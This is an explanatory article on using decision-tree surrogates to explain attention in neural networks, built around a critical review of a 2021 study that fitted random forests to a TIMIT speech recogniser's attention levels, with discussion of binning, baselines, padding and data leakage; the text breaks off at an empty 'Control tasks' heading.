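# Decision-tree surrogates for the attention of neural networks

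## Attention weights, decision trees and surrogate models

A decision-tree surrogate for attention is a set of simple rules, learned from data, that predicts how a neural network will spread its attention weights over its input. The weights are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much each part of the input counts, and the network computes a new set for each piece of output. Anyone can print the weights, and they are more useful to look at than most of a network's internals, but explaining why they have the values they do is harder. One approach is to sort the weights into a few levels and train decision trees to predict each level from the levels at earlier steps. *Explaining the Attention Mechanism of End-to-End Speech Recognition Using Decision Trees* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to a speech recogniser. The trees' accuracy and the tests inside them then serve as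 an account of how the network behaves.

### Attention in an encoder-decoder network

Many tasks involve turning one sequence into another, such as translating an English sentence into French or transcribing a recording into phonemes (the basic sounds of a language). An encoder-decoder network does this in two parts. The encoder converts the input into vectors (lists of numbers). The decoder then produces the output one element at a time, carrying from step to step a state vector that records what it has produced so far.

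In early encoder-decoder translation models, the encoder had to compress the whole input into a single fixed-length vector. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this was a bottleneck, especially for long sentences. Their encoder keeps one vector for every input word, and the decoder receives a new mixture of those vectors at each step. When both designs were trained on sentences of up to 50 words, theirs scored 26.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and the older one scored 17.82.

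The mixture comes about as follows. Before output step i, the network compares the decoder's current state with the encoded vector at each input position j and computes a score, which can be any number, positive or negative. (In the translation network a small neural network does the scoring, and it learns along with everything else.) The softmax formula then turns the scores of that step into weights:

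weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / [exp(score(i, 1)) + exp(score(i, 2)) + … + exp(score(i, L))]

Here L is the number of input positions and exp is the exponential function. The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights of a step sum to 1. The network multiplies each encoded vector by its weight, adds up the results and passes the sum to the decoder, which produces an output and updates its state. The network then repeats the scoring for the next step.

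Take an invented case with five input positions and three outputs. At the first step the scores are 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are roughly 7.39, 2.72, 2.72, 1 and 1, which add up to 14.83, so the weights are 0.50, 0.18, 0.18, 0.07 and 0.07. Those five numbers are one attention row. Two more steps give two more rows, and the rows together form the attention matrix:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
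|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output step 1 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Output step 2 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Output step 3 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

Every row sums to 1. Nothing constrains the columns: position 1 collects 0.75 over the three steps and position 5 only 0.32.

Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so irrelevant positions always keep a small share. This matters more for speech than for translation, because a recording can have thousands of short frames, while a sentence has dozens of words. In *Attention-Based Models for Speech Recognition*, Chorowski, Bahdanau and colleagues (2015) worried that these small shares would add noise to the mixture. One remedy they describe is to multiply every score by a constant above 1 before applying softmax. Doubling the scores of the first step above raises its largest weight from 0.50 to 0.76.

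In the invented matrix the heaviest weight moves from left to right, as it often does in real matrices. Chorowski and colleagues found this pattern in their phoneme recogniser, as expected, since the sounds of an utterance come in the same order as their symbols. An earlier speech model, in *End-to-end Continuous Speech Recognition using Attention-based Recurrent NN* (2014), included a penalty to push the focus forward. Translation is less regular. When the network of Bahdanau and colleagues translated "European Economic Area" into French, its heaviest weight jumped ahead to "Area" and then stepped back one word at a time, because French puts the noun first. Still, one row is usually a fair guide to the next, and some networks use this link by feeding the previous row into the scoring (location-aware attention).

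*A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022) describes the same sequence of scores, weights and weighted average in networks for images, video and recommendations. It treats each weight as a direct indication of how important one part of the input is relative to the rest. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, are more doubtful, because an explanation that stops at the weights leaves out how the network computes them from its raw input and its memory. A model that predicts the weights themselves is one way to try to fill that gap.

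### How a decision tree grows

A decision tree classifies an example by testing its features in sequence. Each inner node contains a test, each branch corresponds to an outcome of that test, and each leaf corresponds to a class. Classification starts at the top node and follows the branch for each outcome down to a leaf.

The usual way of growing a tree from data relies on entropy, a measure of how mixed a set of examples is. If a proportion p of the set belongs to one class and the rest to another, then

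entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The value is 0 bits when all the examples share a class and 1 bit when the classes split evenly. A good test divides a mixed set into purer subsets, and its information gain is the drop in entropy:

gain = entropy of the whole set − weighted average entropy of the subsets

where each subset's weight is its share of the examples.

Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, gives an example with fourteen Saturday mornings, each with a known outlook, temperature, humidity and wind. Nine suit some unspecified activity and five do not, so the entropy of the set is 0.940 bits. Splitting by outlook gives five sunny mornings (two suitable), four overcast ones (all suitable) and five rainy ones (three suitable), with entropies of 0.971, 0 and 0.971. Their weighted average is 0.694, so the gain is 0.246 bits. The gain would be 0.151 for humidity, 0.048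 for wind and 0.029 for temperature. Outlook has the largest gain, so it becomes the test at the top of the tree.

The procedure then repeats inside each subset. The overcast mornings already share a class, so that branch ends in a leaf. Humidity completely separates the classes among the sunny mornings, and wind does the same among the rainy ones. The finished tree has three tests and five leaves. It does not test temperature, although temperature had a small positive gain at the start.

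This method is greedy. It takes the best split available at each node and does not go back, so it can overlook a better tree, as Quinlan concedes. Many trees can usually classify the same training set correctly. Quinlan draws a much larger one for the same fourteen mornings and calls it "suspect as an 'explanation'" because of its size. His preference for the small tree is sensible, but it is not determined by the data alone, which matters if the tree is to be read as an explanation.

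When features are numbers, the tests compare them with thresholds. For attention levels that run from 1 to 10, a split condition might be "the level at this position one step earlier is above 7". Real data rarely separate as neatly as the Saturday mornings, and tree-growing programs commonly stop at a set depth or when a leaf would contain too few examples. The leaf then holds a mixture of classes, and the tree predicts the majority class. Silas, the program that Wang and colleagues used, follows the same entropy criterion but accepts a wider range of tests. A node may contain any logical formula over the features, including a comparison of one feature with another (Bride, Hóu and colleagues, *Silas*, 2019).

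Deep trees tend to overfit, picking up chance patterns in the training data, while shallow trees miss real ones. The standard compromise is a forest of many trees, each grown on a random resample of the training examples, with only a random subset of the features considered at each node. In *Random Forests*, Breiman has the trees vote for the most popular class; Bride and colleagues instead combine the class proportions at the leaves. Either way, the chance patterns picked up by single trees partly cancel out. However, a forest is harder to read than a single tree. A person can follow one path through a small tree, but a forest of a hundred trees has a hundred paths for every example, so readers have to rely on summaries of them.

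### Surrogates and fidelity

A surrogate is a simpler model trained to imitate a network, or part of one, and used as an explanation of it. A surrogate tree is trained like an ordinary decision tree, except that the label for each example is what the network produced instead of the true class.

*Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea of distilling a trained network into a decision tree to *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996). In ordinary tree-growing, few training examples reach the lower nodes, so the splits there are often poor. Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, addresses this by generating artificial examples that satisfy all the tests on the path so far and using the network as an oracle to label them. It considered at least 1,000 examples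 before choosing any split, and Craven and Shavlik capped each tree at 15 inner nodes so that people could read it. A tree fitted only to stored attention matrices cannot draw on newly generated examples, so its lower splits depend on the few recorded examples that reach them.

Craven and Shavlik also distinguished accuracy from fidelity. Accuracy is the share of test examples on which the tree gives the true class. Fidelity is the share on which the tree agrees with the network, whether or not the network is right. On a heart-disease data set, their tree had an accuracy of 81.8% (the network's was 84.5%) and a fidelity of 94.1%. On a set of DNA sequences called promoters, the tree's accuracy was 87.6% and its fidelity only 85.7%. The promoter tree matched the true class more often than it matched the network, so it was a decent classifier but a weaker guide to the network. Fidelity is the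 relevant measure when a tree is used to explain a network, and even a tree with high fidelity will differ from the network in some cases.

A second line of work extracted finite-state machines from recurrent networks, which carry a memory vector from step to step. A finite-state machine is a list of discrete states with rules for moving between them. Danesh and colleagues cite such work on networks that had learned simple formal languages, from 1998 onwards, and on networks that control agents in games and other tasks, from 2019. In the version they use, additional small networks convert the continuous memory and the features of each observation into codes whose units can only be −1, 0 or 1. One then runs the network and records which code follows which. Sorting attention weights into levels similarly gives up detail deliberately, so that one can write rules about the result.

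Their results also show that such rules can mislead a reader. One machine, extracted from a network that played the Atari game Seaquest, had 2,167 states, and at 46 of them the next state depended on what was on the screen. A reader would naturally have taken these branches for the strategy, but in that deterministic version of the game, the score stayed at 2,580 when Danesh and colleagues removed all but one branch at each of the 46 states.

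Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used a different design, the soft decision tree. Each inner node applies a learned filter to the whole input and gives the probability of taking the right branch, and each leaf holds a fixed probability distribution over the classes. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, such a tree reached at most 94.45% accuracy when trained on the true labels and 96.76% when trained on a blend of the labels and a neural network's predictions. The network itself reached 99.21%. Frosst and Hinton wanted to replace the network with a tree whose decisions a person could follow.

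Wu and colleagues doubt that fitting a tree to a network after training will achieve much. Ordinary training does not push a network towards logic that a small tree could express, so a tree small enough to follow by hand will generally oversimplify. They instead change the training, adding a penalty that favours networks which small trees approximate well. This helps only if the network can be retrained. Otherwise, the options are a small tree with low fidelity, a tree too large to read, or something in between.

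### What goes in and what comes out

Surrogates also differ in their inputs and in what they predict, which affects what one can learn from them. Craven and Shavlik's trees take the network's inputs and predict its outputs. A tree with high fidelity shows roughly what the network does over the range of inputs tested, but not how the network does it. Frosst and Hinton say their own tree mimics the network's input-output function but "works in a completely different way".

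A surrogate tree can also predict something inside the network from the network's inputs. For instance, it could use the loudness and pitch of each stretch of a recording to predict whether the decoder will give that stretch a high attention weight. A faithful tree would connect attention to properties of sound that a person can hear.

The decision trees that Wang and colleagues built as surrogates for attention predict the attention level at the current output step from the levels at earlier steps. Their features include neither properties of the recording nor the decoder's state. By contrast, the next state of the finite-state machines depends on both the memory and the incoming observation. A rule from such a tree therefore describes how attention levels tend to follow one another. It can be accurate even where the earlier level did not cause the later one, because the same stretch of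 sound produced both. Fidelity here means agreement with the network's own weights, so a tree could perfectly predict the attention of a speech recogniser that transcribes badly.

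## A study that fitted decision trees to the attention of a speech recogniser

By 2021, attention had greatly improved end-to-end speech recognition, in which a single network turns a recording into symbols without a separate pronunciation dictionary. But Wang and colleagues thought nobody yet had a clear picture of how attention behaves. They set out to explain how the levels in one attention row depend on those in earlier rows.

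### The recogniser and its recordings

The network is a fairly small encoder-decoder. The encoder has two layers of LSTM (long short-term memory) units, and the decoder has one. These units learn what to keep in memory and what to discard at each step. The network uses hybrid attention, which Chorowski and colleagues had proposed for speech. It scores each frame of the recording using the decoder's state, the encoded sound of that frame, and the attention weights that the frame and its neighbours received one step earlier.

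Chorowski and colleagues added the previous row because content-based attention has trouble with repetition. If two stretches of a recording sound alike, they get similar scores wherever they occur. The previous row should narrow the choice to a few frames, and the content should then pick the right one. In their own recogniser, the addition reduced the phoneme error rate from 18.7% to 18.0%. (This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra phonemes, divided by the number of phonemes in the correct transcript.)

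Wang and colleagues trained their network for 1,000 epochs, or full passes through the training data, on TIMIT, a corpus of read American English. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *The DARPA TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus (TIMIT)*, each of 630 speakers from eight dialect regions read ten sentences, which gives 6,300 recordings. Two of the ten sentences were the same for everybody, and researchers often leave those out. Without them, the test portion has 1,344 recordings, including a core set of 192. The training portion has 3,696 recordings, which last about 3.1 hours in total and average 304 frames each, at one frame every 10 milliseconds, according to *Online Sequence Training of Recurrent Neural Networks with Connectionist Temporal Classification* (2015).

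TIMIT's transcripts also mark where each phoneme begins and ends, so one can check whether a recogniser's attention falls on the right sound. The decision trees do not use these marks, so their accuracy measures only their fidelity to the recogniser's attention.

Wang and colleagues fitted the trees to the attention matrices of the 770 files with the lowest phoneme error rates. The core test set is too small to supply all of these files, so at least 578 must come from outside it. The network had already processed any files from the training portion 1,000 times, so its attention on them may be tidier than on new speech.

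Choosing the best files also means that the trees describe attention when recognition goes well, and attention can look very different when recognition fails. Chorowski and colleagues made some very long recordings by joining test utterances end to end. Their content-based network followed roughly the first 40 phonemes, then jumped to the end of the recording and cycled over the last ten. When their location-aware network failed, it stopped picking out particular frames. Forests grown on the 770 best files would have had little chance to learn either pattern.

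### From attention weights to training examples

An invented recording with five frames and four output steps illustrates how the study prepared its data. The table gives each attention weight, followed by its level in brackets.

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output step 1 | 0.62 (10) | 0.24 (7) | 0.08 (4) | 0.04 (2) | 0.02 (1) |
| Output step 2 | 0.27 (8) | 0.51 (9) | 0.15 (6) | 0.06 (3) | 0.01 (1) |
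| Output step 3 | 0.05 (3) | 0.20 (7) | 0.55 (10) | 0.17 (6) | 0.03 (2) |
| Output step 4 | 0.07 (4) | 0.09 (5) | 0.13 (5) | 0.30 (8) | 0.41 (9) |

Wang and colleagues use ten levels, each containing the same number of weights. The example has twenty weights, so each level gets two. The smallest, 0.01 and 0.02, go into level 1, and the largest, 0.55 and 0.62, into level 10. A level therefore shows a weight's rank but little about its size. The weight 0.13 shares level 5 with 0.09, although it is closer to 0.15, which is in level 6.

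Recordings differ in length, so their matrices differ in size. The next step is to fill each matrix out with zeros until all of them measure 100 by 659. Since real levels start at 1, a zero always means padding. If the common size in the example were 5 by 7, the result would be:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
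| Row 3 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The features for a row are the p rows before it, joined end to end, with p running from 1 to 8. For row 3 with p = 2, they are rows 1 and 2: 10, 7, 4, 2, 1, 0, 0, 8, 9, 6, 3, 1, 0, 0. At full size, each earlier row adds 659 features, so eight rows give 5,272.

The label comes from the row to be predicted. A cell is "high" if its level is above 5 and "low" otherwise, so the five real cells of row 3 become low, high, high, high and low. The trees only have to predict whether a weight ranks above the median, not which of the ten levels it has. The choice of two classes may be partly due to the software. Silas can handle more, but Bride and colleagues had developed its tools for explaining a forest only for two-class problems.

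### Growing and testing the forests

Wang and colleagues shuffled the data, used 80% to grow the forests and kept 20% for testing. Each forest had 100 trees, with a maximum depth of 64 and at least 64 training examples in every leaf. They repeated this with different numbers of earlier rows.

These settings match one of the combinations that Bride and colleagues used to compare Silas with other forest programs. However, their smallest data set had 72,983 examples, enough for a tree with over a thousand leaves of 64 examples each. A data set drawn from 770 files may be far smaller, depending on what counts as an example.

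### Results

In Wang and colleagues' study, the forests predicted the labels with around 80% accuracy for most rows. Accuracy was higher for the early rows and unstable for the late ones.

Both departures from 80% may have fairly simple explanations. A TIMIT recording begins with a short silence, which has its own symbol in the transcript. In NIST's sample sentence, "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year", the silence lasts 7,470 samples. *TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus* (Garofolo, Lamel and colleagues, 1993) lists a rate of 16,000 samples per second, so the silence lasts just under half a second. This could lead the network to attend to much the same place in every recording during the first few outputs. By the twentieth output, the network has reached different points in different recordings because their wording and speaking rate differ, so a tree has to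 use earlier rows to estimate the position in each one.

The late rows probably have too few examples. The sample sentence lasts 3.9 seconds and has 41 phoneme segments, counting the silences at either end. At the same rate, a recording of average length would have about 32. Few recordings can have real attention weights in row 70 or row 80, and an accuracy calculated from so few will fluctuate.

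Wang and colleagues found that the number of earlier rows made a difference, but that using more than four brought no further gain. This may be because older rows contain nothing useful that the recent ones lack, but the way forests grow could also contribute. Silas considers only some of the features at each split, and Bride and colleagues assume in their estimate of its running time that this number is the square root of the total. If so, any given feature would be available at about one split in 26 when p is 1, but only one in 73 when p is 8. Adding older rows would therefore make the most recent levels, which are probably the most useful, available less often. A forest could then lose about as much information this way as it gained from the extra rows.

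Higher attention levels appeared more often than lower ones in the trees' split conditions. Silas calculates an influence score for each feature, which measures its share in the predictions. These scores were highest for levels from the row just before the predicted one and decreased for rows further back.

Wang and colleagues conclude that attention levels depend largely on their own previous states (the levels at earlier steps), and not on the patterns in the encoder and decoder. However, the trees never received those patterns as features. They also conclude, more cautiously, that the default attention mechanism seems to give more weight to closer states and does poorly at modelling long-term dependencies between attention states.

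### Gaps in the description

Wang and colleagues leave out several details that affect the meaning of these results, including whether each cell of a row has its own forest. Each cell probably does, because all the cells in a row share the same features, which are the whole rows before it. A single forest for the row would be trained on 659 identical lists of features with different labels, and it could not distinguish one frame from another unless the frame's position were an additional feature.

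If every cell has its own forest, each file provides one example per forest. Eighty per cent of the 770 files is 616, and a tree grown on 616 examples with at least 64 in each leaf can have at most nine leaves. Such a tree has no more than eight tests, so it would never reach the depth limit of 64. A person could easily read one tree of this size, but predicting every cell from row 2 to row 100 would take 65,241 forests, or about 6.5 million trees, for a single value of p.

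If a single forest were instead used for a whole row, with position as an extra feature, it would have 405,944 training cells, including padding, and a tree could have more than 6,000 leaves. The same settings could therefore produce very small or very large trees. Wang and colleagues do not print a tree, so readers cannot tell which kind the study produced or trace a prediction through one.

It is also unclear whether the shuffled split puts different recordings in the 80% and the 20%. It does if there is one forest per cell, because each recording then supplies only one example to each forest. If a forest's examples include several cells from the same recording, some could end up in the training data and others in the test data. The test would then be easier than it appears, because the forest would have been trained on parts of the same recordings.

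Even a split by recording leaves some overlap between the training and test data if the shuffle ignores speakers and texts. Researchers usually keep eight sentences per speaker, and seven speakers read each of five of these. A shuffle can therefore put one person's reading of a sentence in the training data and another person's in the test data. It can also divide a single speaker's recordings between the two. NIST's division avoids both problems by keeping the test speakers and sentences out of the training portion. The overlap probably matters less for attention levels than for recognising words, but the reported accuracy is still for material quite similar to the training data.

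Wang and colleagues also do not say whether padded cells counted towards accuracy. Assuming the network uses one frame every 10 milliseconds, the sample sentence has 386 frames. With 41 outputs, it would fill 15,826 of the 65,900 cells in a padded matrix, leaving about three quarters as padding. The share of padding would be larger for a typical recording, which is shorter.

The results suggest that Wang and colleagues left out at least the rows that consist entirely of padding. Those rows are easy to predict because a row of zeros always follows another row of zeros. If they had been included, accuracy in the late rows should have been steady and close to 100%, but it was unstable. It is harder to rule out that the study counted the padded columns to the right of each real row. A recording of average length has real weights in only 304 of the 659 columns. If the other columns counted as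 "low", a rule that always answered "low" would be right for roughly 77% of the cells in such a row, which is uncomfortably close to the reported accuracy.

Another difficulty is that Wang and colleagues give the encoder's size as 100 and the decoder's as 659, which looks like a slip in the text. The encoder's size should correspond to the number of frames and the decoder's to the number of phonemes, and speech has many more frames than phonemes. At 10 milliseconds per frame, 100 frames cover one second. At the rate of the sample sentence, 659 phonemes would take about a minute to say, but Chorowski and colleagues note that most TIMIT recordings last under five seconds.

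The sizes make sense if they are swapped, which is almost certainly what Wang and colleagues meant. A recording with 659 frames lasts 6.6 seconds and would contain about 70 phonemes at the same rate, which is within a limit of 100. The swap matters because it changes the meaning of "the previous row". If the 100 rows were positions in the recording, the trees would be predicting the attention on one stretch of sound from the attention on the stretch before it. We would then learn from them how smoothly attention is spread over a recording, but not how it moves from one output to the next.

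### Later work

The computer-science bibliography dblp lists the study by Wang and colleagues as a preprint from 2021. Nobody appears to have published a replication since, or applied the procedure to another recogniser, so the accuracy of around 80% comes from one network, one corpus and one selection of files. A replication would not be especially hard, because TIMIT is still available under licence, Silas has an education version that anyone can download, and a network with three LSTM layers is tiny by current standards. Printing a few of the trees and reporting accuracy separately for real and padded cells would resolve most of the uncertainty about what the forests learned.

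## What attention levels and prediction accuracy measure

Wang and colleagues' forests agreed with the recogniser on around 80% of the labels. How good that is depends on how "high" is defined and on how well a much cruder rule would do on the same cells.

### Where equal-count levels put the line

The ten levels contain equal numbers of weights, so the boundary between "low" and "high" is the median weight across all the recordings. Half of all real cells therefore count as "high", whatever the weights' values.

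The median attention weight in a row of L frames cannot exceed 2/L, because the weights sum to 1 and at least half of them are at or above the median. For a TIMIT recording of average length (304 frames), that limit is 0.0066. The median will usually be much lower, because a few frames receive most of the attention.

Suppose that in a row of 100 frames, 10 frames share 0.95 of the attention and the other 90 share 0.05. Each of the 10 peak frames has a weight of about 0.095, and each of the others has about 0.0006. A threshold at the row's median labels 50 frames "high", which are the 10 peak frames and 40 of the others. Those 40 together receive about 0.02 of the attention, and their weights barely differ from those of the 50 "low" frames.

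Accuracy weights all 100 cells equally, so a surrogate that predicted every tail cell correctly and every peak cell incorrectly would score 90%, even though it missed 95% of the attention. A surrogate that predicted every peak cell correctly and guessed in the tail would score about 55%.

Wang and colleagues describe their levels as the strength of attention, and for that purpose most of the "high" cells in such a row are mislabelled. Ranks might still be useful to someone studying how the network scores frames, including those in the tail, because softmax preserves order, so the ranking of the weights within a row is also the ranking of the scores behind them.

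Pooling all the recordings also tends to give long recordings more "low" cells, because the average weight is 0.005 in a recording of 200 frames and 0.0017 in one of 600. The column where the padding begins indicates a recording's length, so a forest could use it to gain some accuracy without learning anything about how attention moves.

### Other ways to draw it

*On the Effectiveness of Discretizing Quantitative Attributes in Linear Classifiers* (2017) points out that binning always loses information. Some classifiers need it because they only accept categories. Decision trees can choose their own thresholds, so the earlier rows could have gone into the forests as raw weights, and only the label needs a cutoff.

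Equal-width bins divide the range into intervals of the same size. With ten levels between 0 and 1, each is 0.1 wide, and every cell of the invented row, including the peak, falls into level 1. These bins preserve size differences among large weights. For example, 0.2 and 0.6 fall several levels apart, whereas equal-count levels would probably put both in level 10. However, at most nine cells in any row can exceed 0.1, so nearly all the cells of a long recording would be in level 1.

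Both of these methods ignore class labels. *The Interaction of Entropy-Based Discretization and Sample Size* (2012) explains that entropy-based methods use the labels to choose the cuts that best separate the classes. The version in *Improved Use of Continuous Attributes in C4.5* sorts the training examples by value and looks for thresholds with high information gain, the same measure used to grow a decision tree. Attention weights would need labels from another source, such as TIMIT's phoneme marks, which show whether a frame belongs to the phoneme that the network is producing. The cut would then fall at the weight that best separates frames in that phoneme from the rest, and the bins would keep little information beyond that distinction.

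The simplest alternative is to label only the top few per cent of cells "high". In the invented row, a cutoff at the top 10% selects exactly the ten peak frames. This keeps the location of the focus, which is what people usually look for in an attention matrix, and discards the order within the tail. A fixed percentage may label too many cells "high" in a long recording, where the focus is a smaller share of the row. One could instead use the smallest set of cells that holds 90% of the row's attention, which in the invented row is the same ten frames.

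| Rule for "high" | "High" cells in the invented row | What the label keeps | Score for always answering "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 10 in the peak, 40 in the tail | Rank | 50% |
| Equal-width, above level 5 | None | Size of large weights | 100% |
| Entropy-based, using phoneme marks | Depends on the marks | Match between attention and phoneme | Depends on the marks |
| Top 10% | 10 in the peak | Location of the focus | 90% |

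The last column shows a drawback of the more meaningful cutoffs. When few cells are "high", a useless rule gets excellent accuracy. A study with such labels should report how many of the true peak cells the forest labels "high", and how many of the cells it labels "high" are true peaks.

### What simpler rules would score

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews research that uses a classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from a network's internal vectors. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Answering requires a baseline, and Wang and colleagues report none, so we can't tell whether their 80% is high or low either.

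A baseline that always predicts the majority class scores about 50% on real cells, because the line between "high" and "low" is at the median, so 80% looks good by comparison. A rule that predicts the most common training label for each position in the matrix could do better, without using any earlier attention. At the third output, for example, frame 10 is probably "high" in most recordings and frame 250 "low", because speech starts at the beginning. The rule should do particularly well in the early rows, where the forests also did best.

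The persistence baseline, which copies the previous row, is a harder test. *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation* (Žliobaitė, 2013) applies it to a benchmark in which a classifier predicts, every half hour, whether the electricity price in New South Wales will rise or fall. Always answering "down" is right 58% of the time, while repeating the previous outcome is right 85% of the time because rises and falls come in long runs. Of the 17 published results on these data that the paper lists, 11 are below 85%.

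*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) reports that copying outscored a trained classifier on two data sets besides the electricity data. Copying scored 95.1% against the classifier's 88.0% on forest cover, and 74.5% against 62.0% on poker hands.

Attention rows also tend to resemble the rows before them. In an average TIMIT recording, the focus advances by only nine or ten frames per output, and most of the other cells probably keep their labels. Simply copying each cell's label from the previous row could therefore be accurate. A forest that scores 80% would do worse than copying if cells kept their label 85% of the time, but much better if they kept it only 65% of the time. Wang and colleagues do not report this rate, though anyone with the attention matrices could easily compute it.

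With the study's settings, a trained forest could predict less accurately than copying each cell's previous level. If each cell has its own forest, with at most eight tests per tree, and Silas chooses each test from a random 26 of the 659 features, the cell's own previous level would be available in only about 27% of the trees. The others would have to rely on neighbouring frames.

The gain from adding earlier rows, which continues up to four rows, also does not settle whether the forests do more than copy. Copying needs only one row, but with four rows each test has about twice the chance of being offered at least one recent level of the same cell, so some of the gain could come from better copying.

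One remedy is a score called Kappa-Temporal, which measures accuracy relative to persistence:

Kappa-Temporal = (accuracy − persistence) / (1 − persistence)

The score is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for one that is only as accurate as copying. A predictor with 80% accuracy scores 0.33 if copying is 70% accurate, and −0.33 if copying is 85% accurate.

### Padding

Padded cells are easy to predict, so they can inflate the accuracy. If a share q of the scored cells is padding and the forest gets all of it right, then

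accuracy = q + (1 − q)a

where a is the accuracy on real cells. With q = 0.6 and pure guessing on the real cells (a = 0.5), the result is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A forest that had learned nothing about attention would thus score 80%. These figures are again only an illustration.

The formula can also be used to calculate accuracy on the real cells from overall accuracy. In a matrix 659 columns wide, a recording of average length leaves 54% of each row as padding. If the study included padding in its score, an overall accuracy of 80% would mean about 57% on the real cells.

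The same problem has occurred in language-model research. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) cut or padded every text to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and averaged the prediction error over all positions. Models soon learn to predict padding, so the reported error was close to (1 − p) times the error on real text, where p is the share of padding. Comparisons within one collection of texts remained valid, but absolute values from different collections were no longer comparable. Likewise, a comparison between forests with one and four earlier rows would still be fair if both were scored on the same padded matrices, although padding would shrink the difference and make the 80% figure itself unreliable.

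The usual solution is to mask the padded positions. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) multiplies the error at each padded position by zero and divides the total by the number of real positions. The same method would work for accuracy.

### Neighbouring rows on both sides of the split

A test score is supposed to estimate performance on new material, but it doesn't if the training data contain near-copies of the test examples, a fault statisticians call leakage. In the speech study, pieces of one recording could appear in both the training and test data only if a single forest covered several cells or rows.

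Suppose each row's features are the four rows before it, and row 20 of a recording goes into the test data while row 21 goes into the training data. The features of row 20 are rows 16 to 19, and those of row 21 are rows 17 to 20, so three of the four are the same. With eight earlier rows, seven of the eight are the same. The labels of rows 20 and 21 are probably similar too. A large tree can therefore do well on row 20 by learning patterns specific to that recording, which don't help it predict other recordings.

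Research on human activity recognition gives an idea of how much the choice of split can matter. The task is to work out from sensor readings what somebody is doing, such as walking or cooking, and researchers commonly cut the readings into overlapping windows. Tello, Degeler and Lazovik (2023), in *Too Good To Be True*, trained a random forest on smart-home data, using windows of 30 sensor events that each started one event after the last. Its balanced accuracy (the average over the classes) was 92.9% with a random split, but 60.1% when all the windows from one day had to stay on the same side of the split. For neural networks, splitting by person lowered balanced accuracy from 90.9% to 85.5% on one body-sensor dataset and from 97.6% to 85.5% on another.

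Leakage inflates the scores of some types of model more than others. *Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition* (Dehghani, Glatard and Shihab, 2019) compared four classifiers on recordings of 17 people doing 33 fitness exercises. Decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers scored about 10% lower on average when tested on people outside the training data, and 16% lower when the recording windows overlapped. The scores of two simpler classifiers, which cannot memorise much, hardly changed. By the same logic, leakage would raise the score of a tree with thousands of leaves far more than that of a tree with nine.

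Overlap between windows also affects measured precision. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026), spacing the windows 100 readings apart instead of 2 lowered precision under a random split by a median of 0.256, although part of that drop came from having less training data. Leakage also occurs outside sensor data. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) describes a model that predicts which lines of a program will be removed. Its concordance, roughly the share of pairs it ranks correctly, was 0.83 when the data was split by file. It fell to about 0.75 when lines added together were kept on the same side of the split, and to 0.72 when the model was tested on a later period.

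None of these numbers carries over to attention levels, where the size of the effect is unknown. Repeating the shuffle cannot measure it, because a random split destroys the structure that would reveal the problem, as *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) notes. Measuring it requires splitting the data differently and comparing the results. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, recommends keeping all samples from one patient in the same part of the data. The equivalent here is to keep each recording, and preferably each speaker, in one part. For a single long recording, *Description of Structural Biases and Associated Data in Sensor-Rich Environments* (2021) suggests grouping adjacent frames into longer segments before splitting.

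The procedure has another leak, whichever way the forests were organised. Wang and colleagues set the boundaries of the ten levels before splitting the data, so the test recordings helped to determine them. *REFORMS* classes a similar practice, normalising training and test data together, as leakage. It probably does not matter here, because 770 recordings must produce several million weights, and leaving out a fifth of them would hardly move a boundary.

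### Keeping only the best-recognised files

The accuracy also depends on which recordings the study kept, which were the 770 with the lowest error rates. Attention tends to be more orderly when recognition succeeds, so it is probably easier for the forests to predict on these recordings.

Suppose that these files came from the 1,344 recordings in TIMIT's test portion, and that the forests would have scored 60% (an invented figure) on the 574 rejected ones. The overall accuracy would then have been 71%. The bias could also go the other way, because attention that gets stuck in one place is useless for recognition but very easy to predict.

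Sorting the recordings by phoneme error rate and reporting prediction accuracy for each band would show whether the two are related. If accuracy dropped clearly in the worst bands, a poorly predicted attention matrix might serve as a warning that the transcript is unreliable.

### Control tasks

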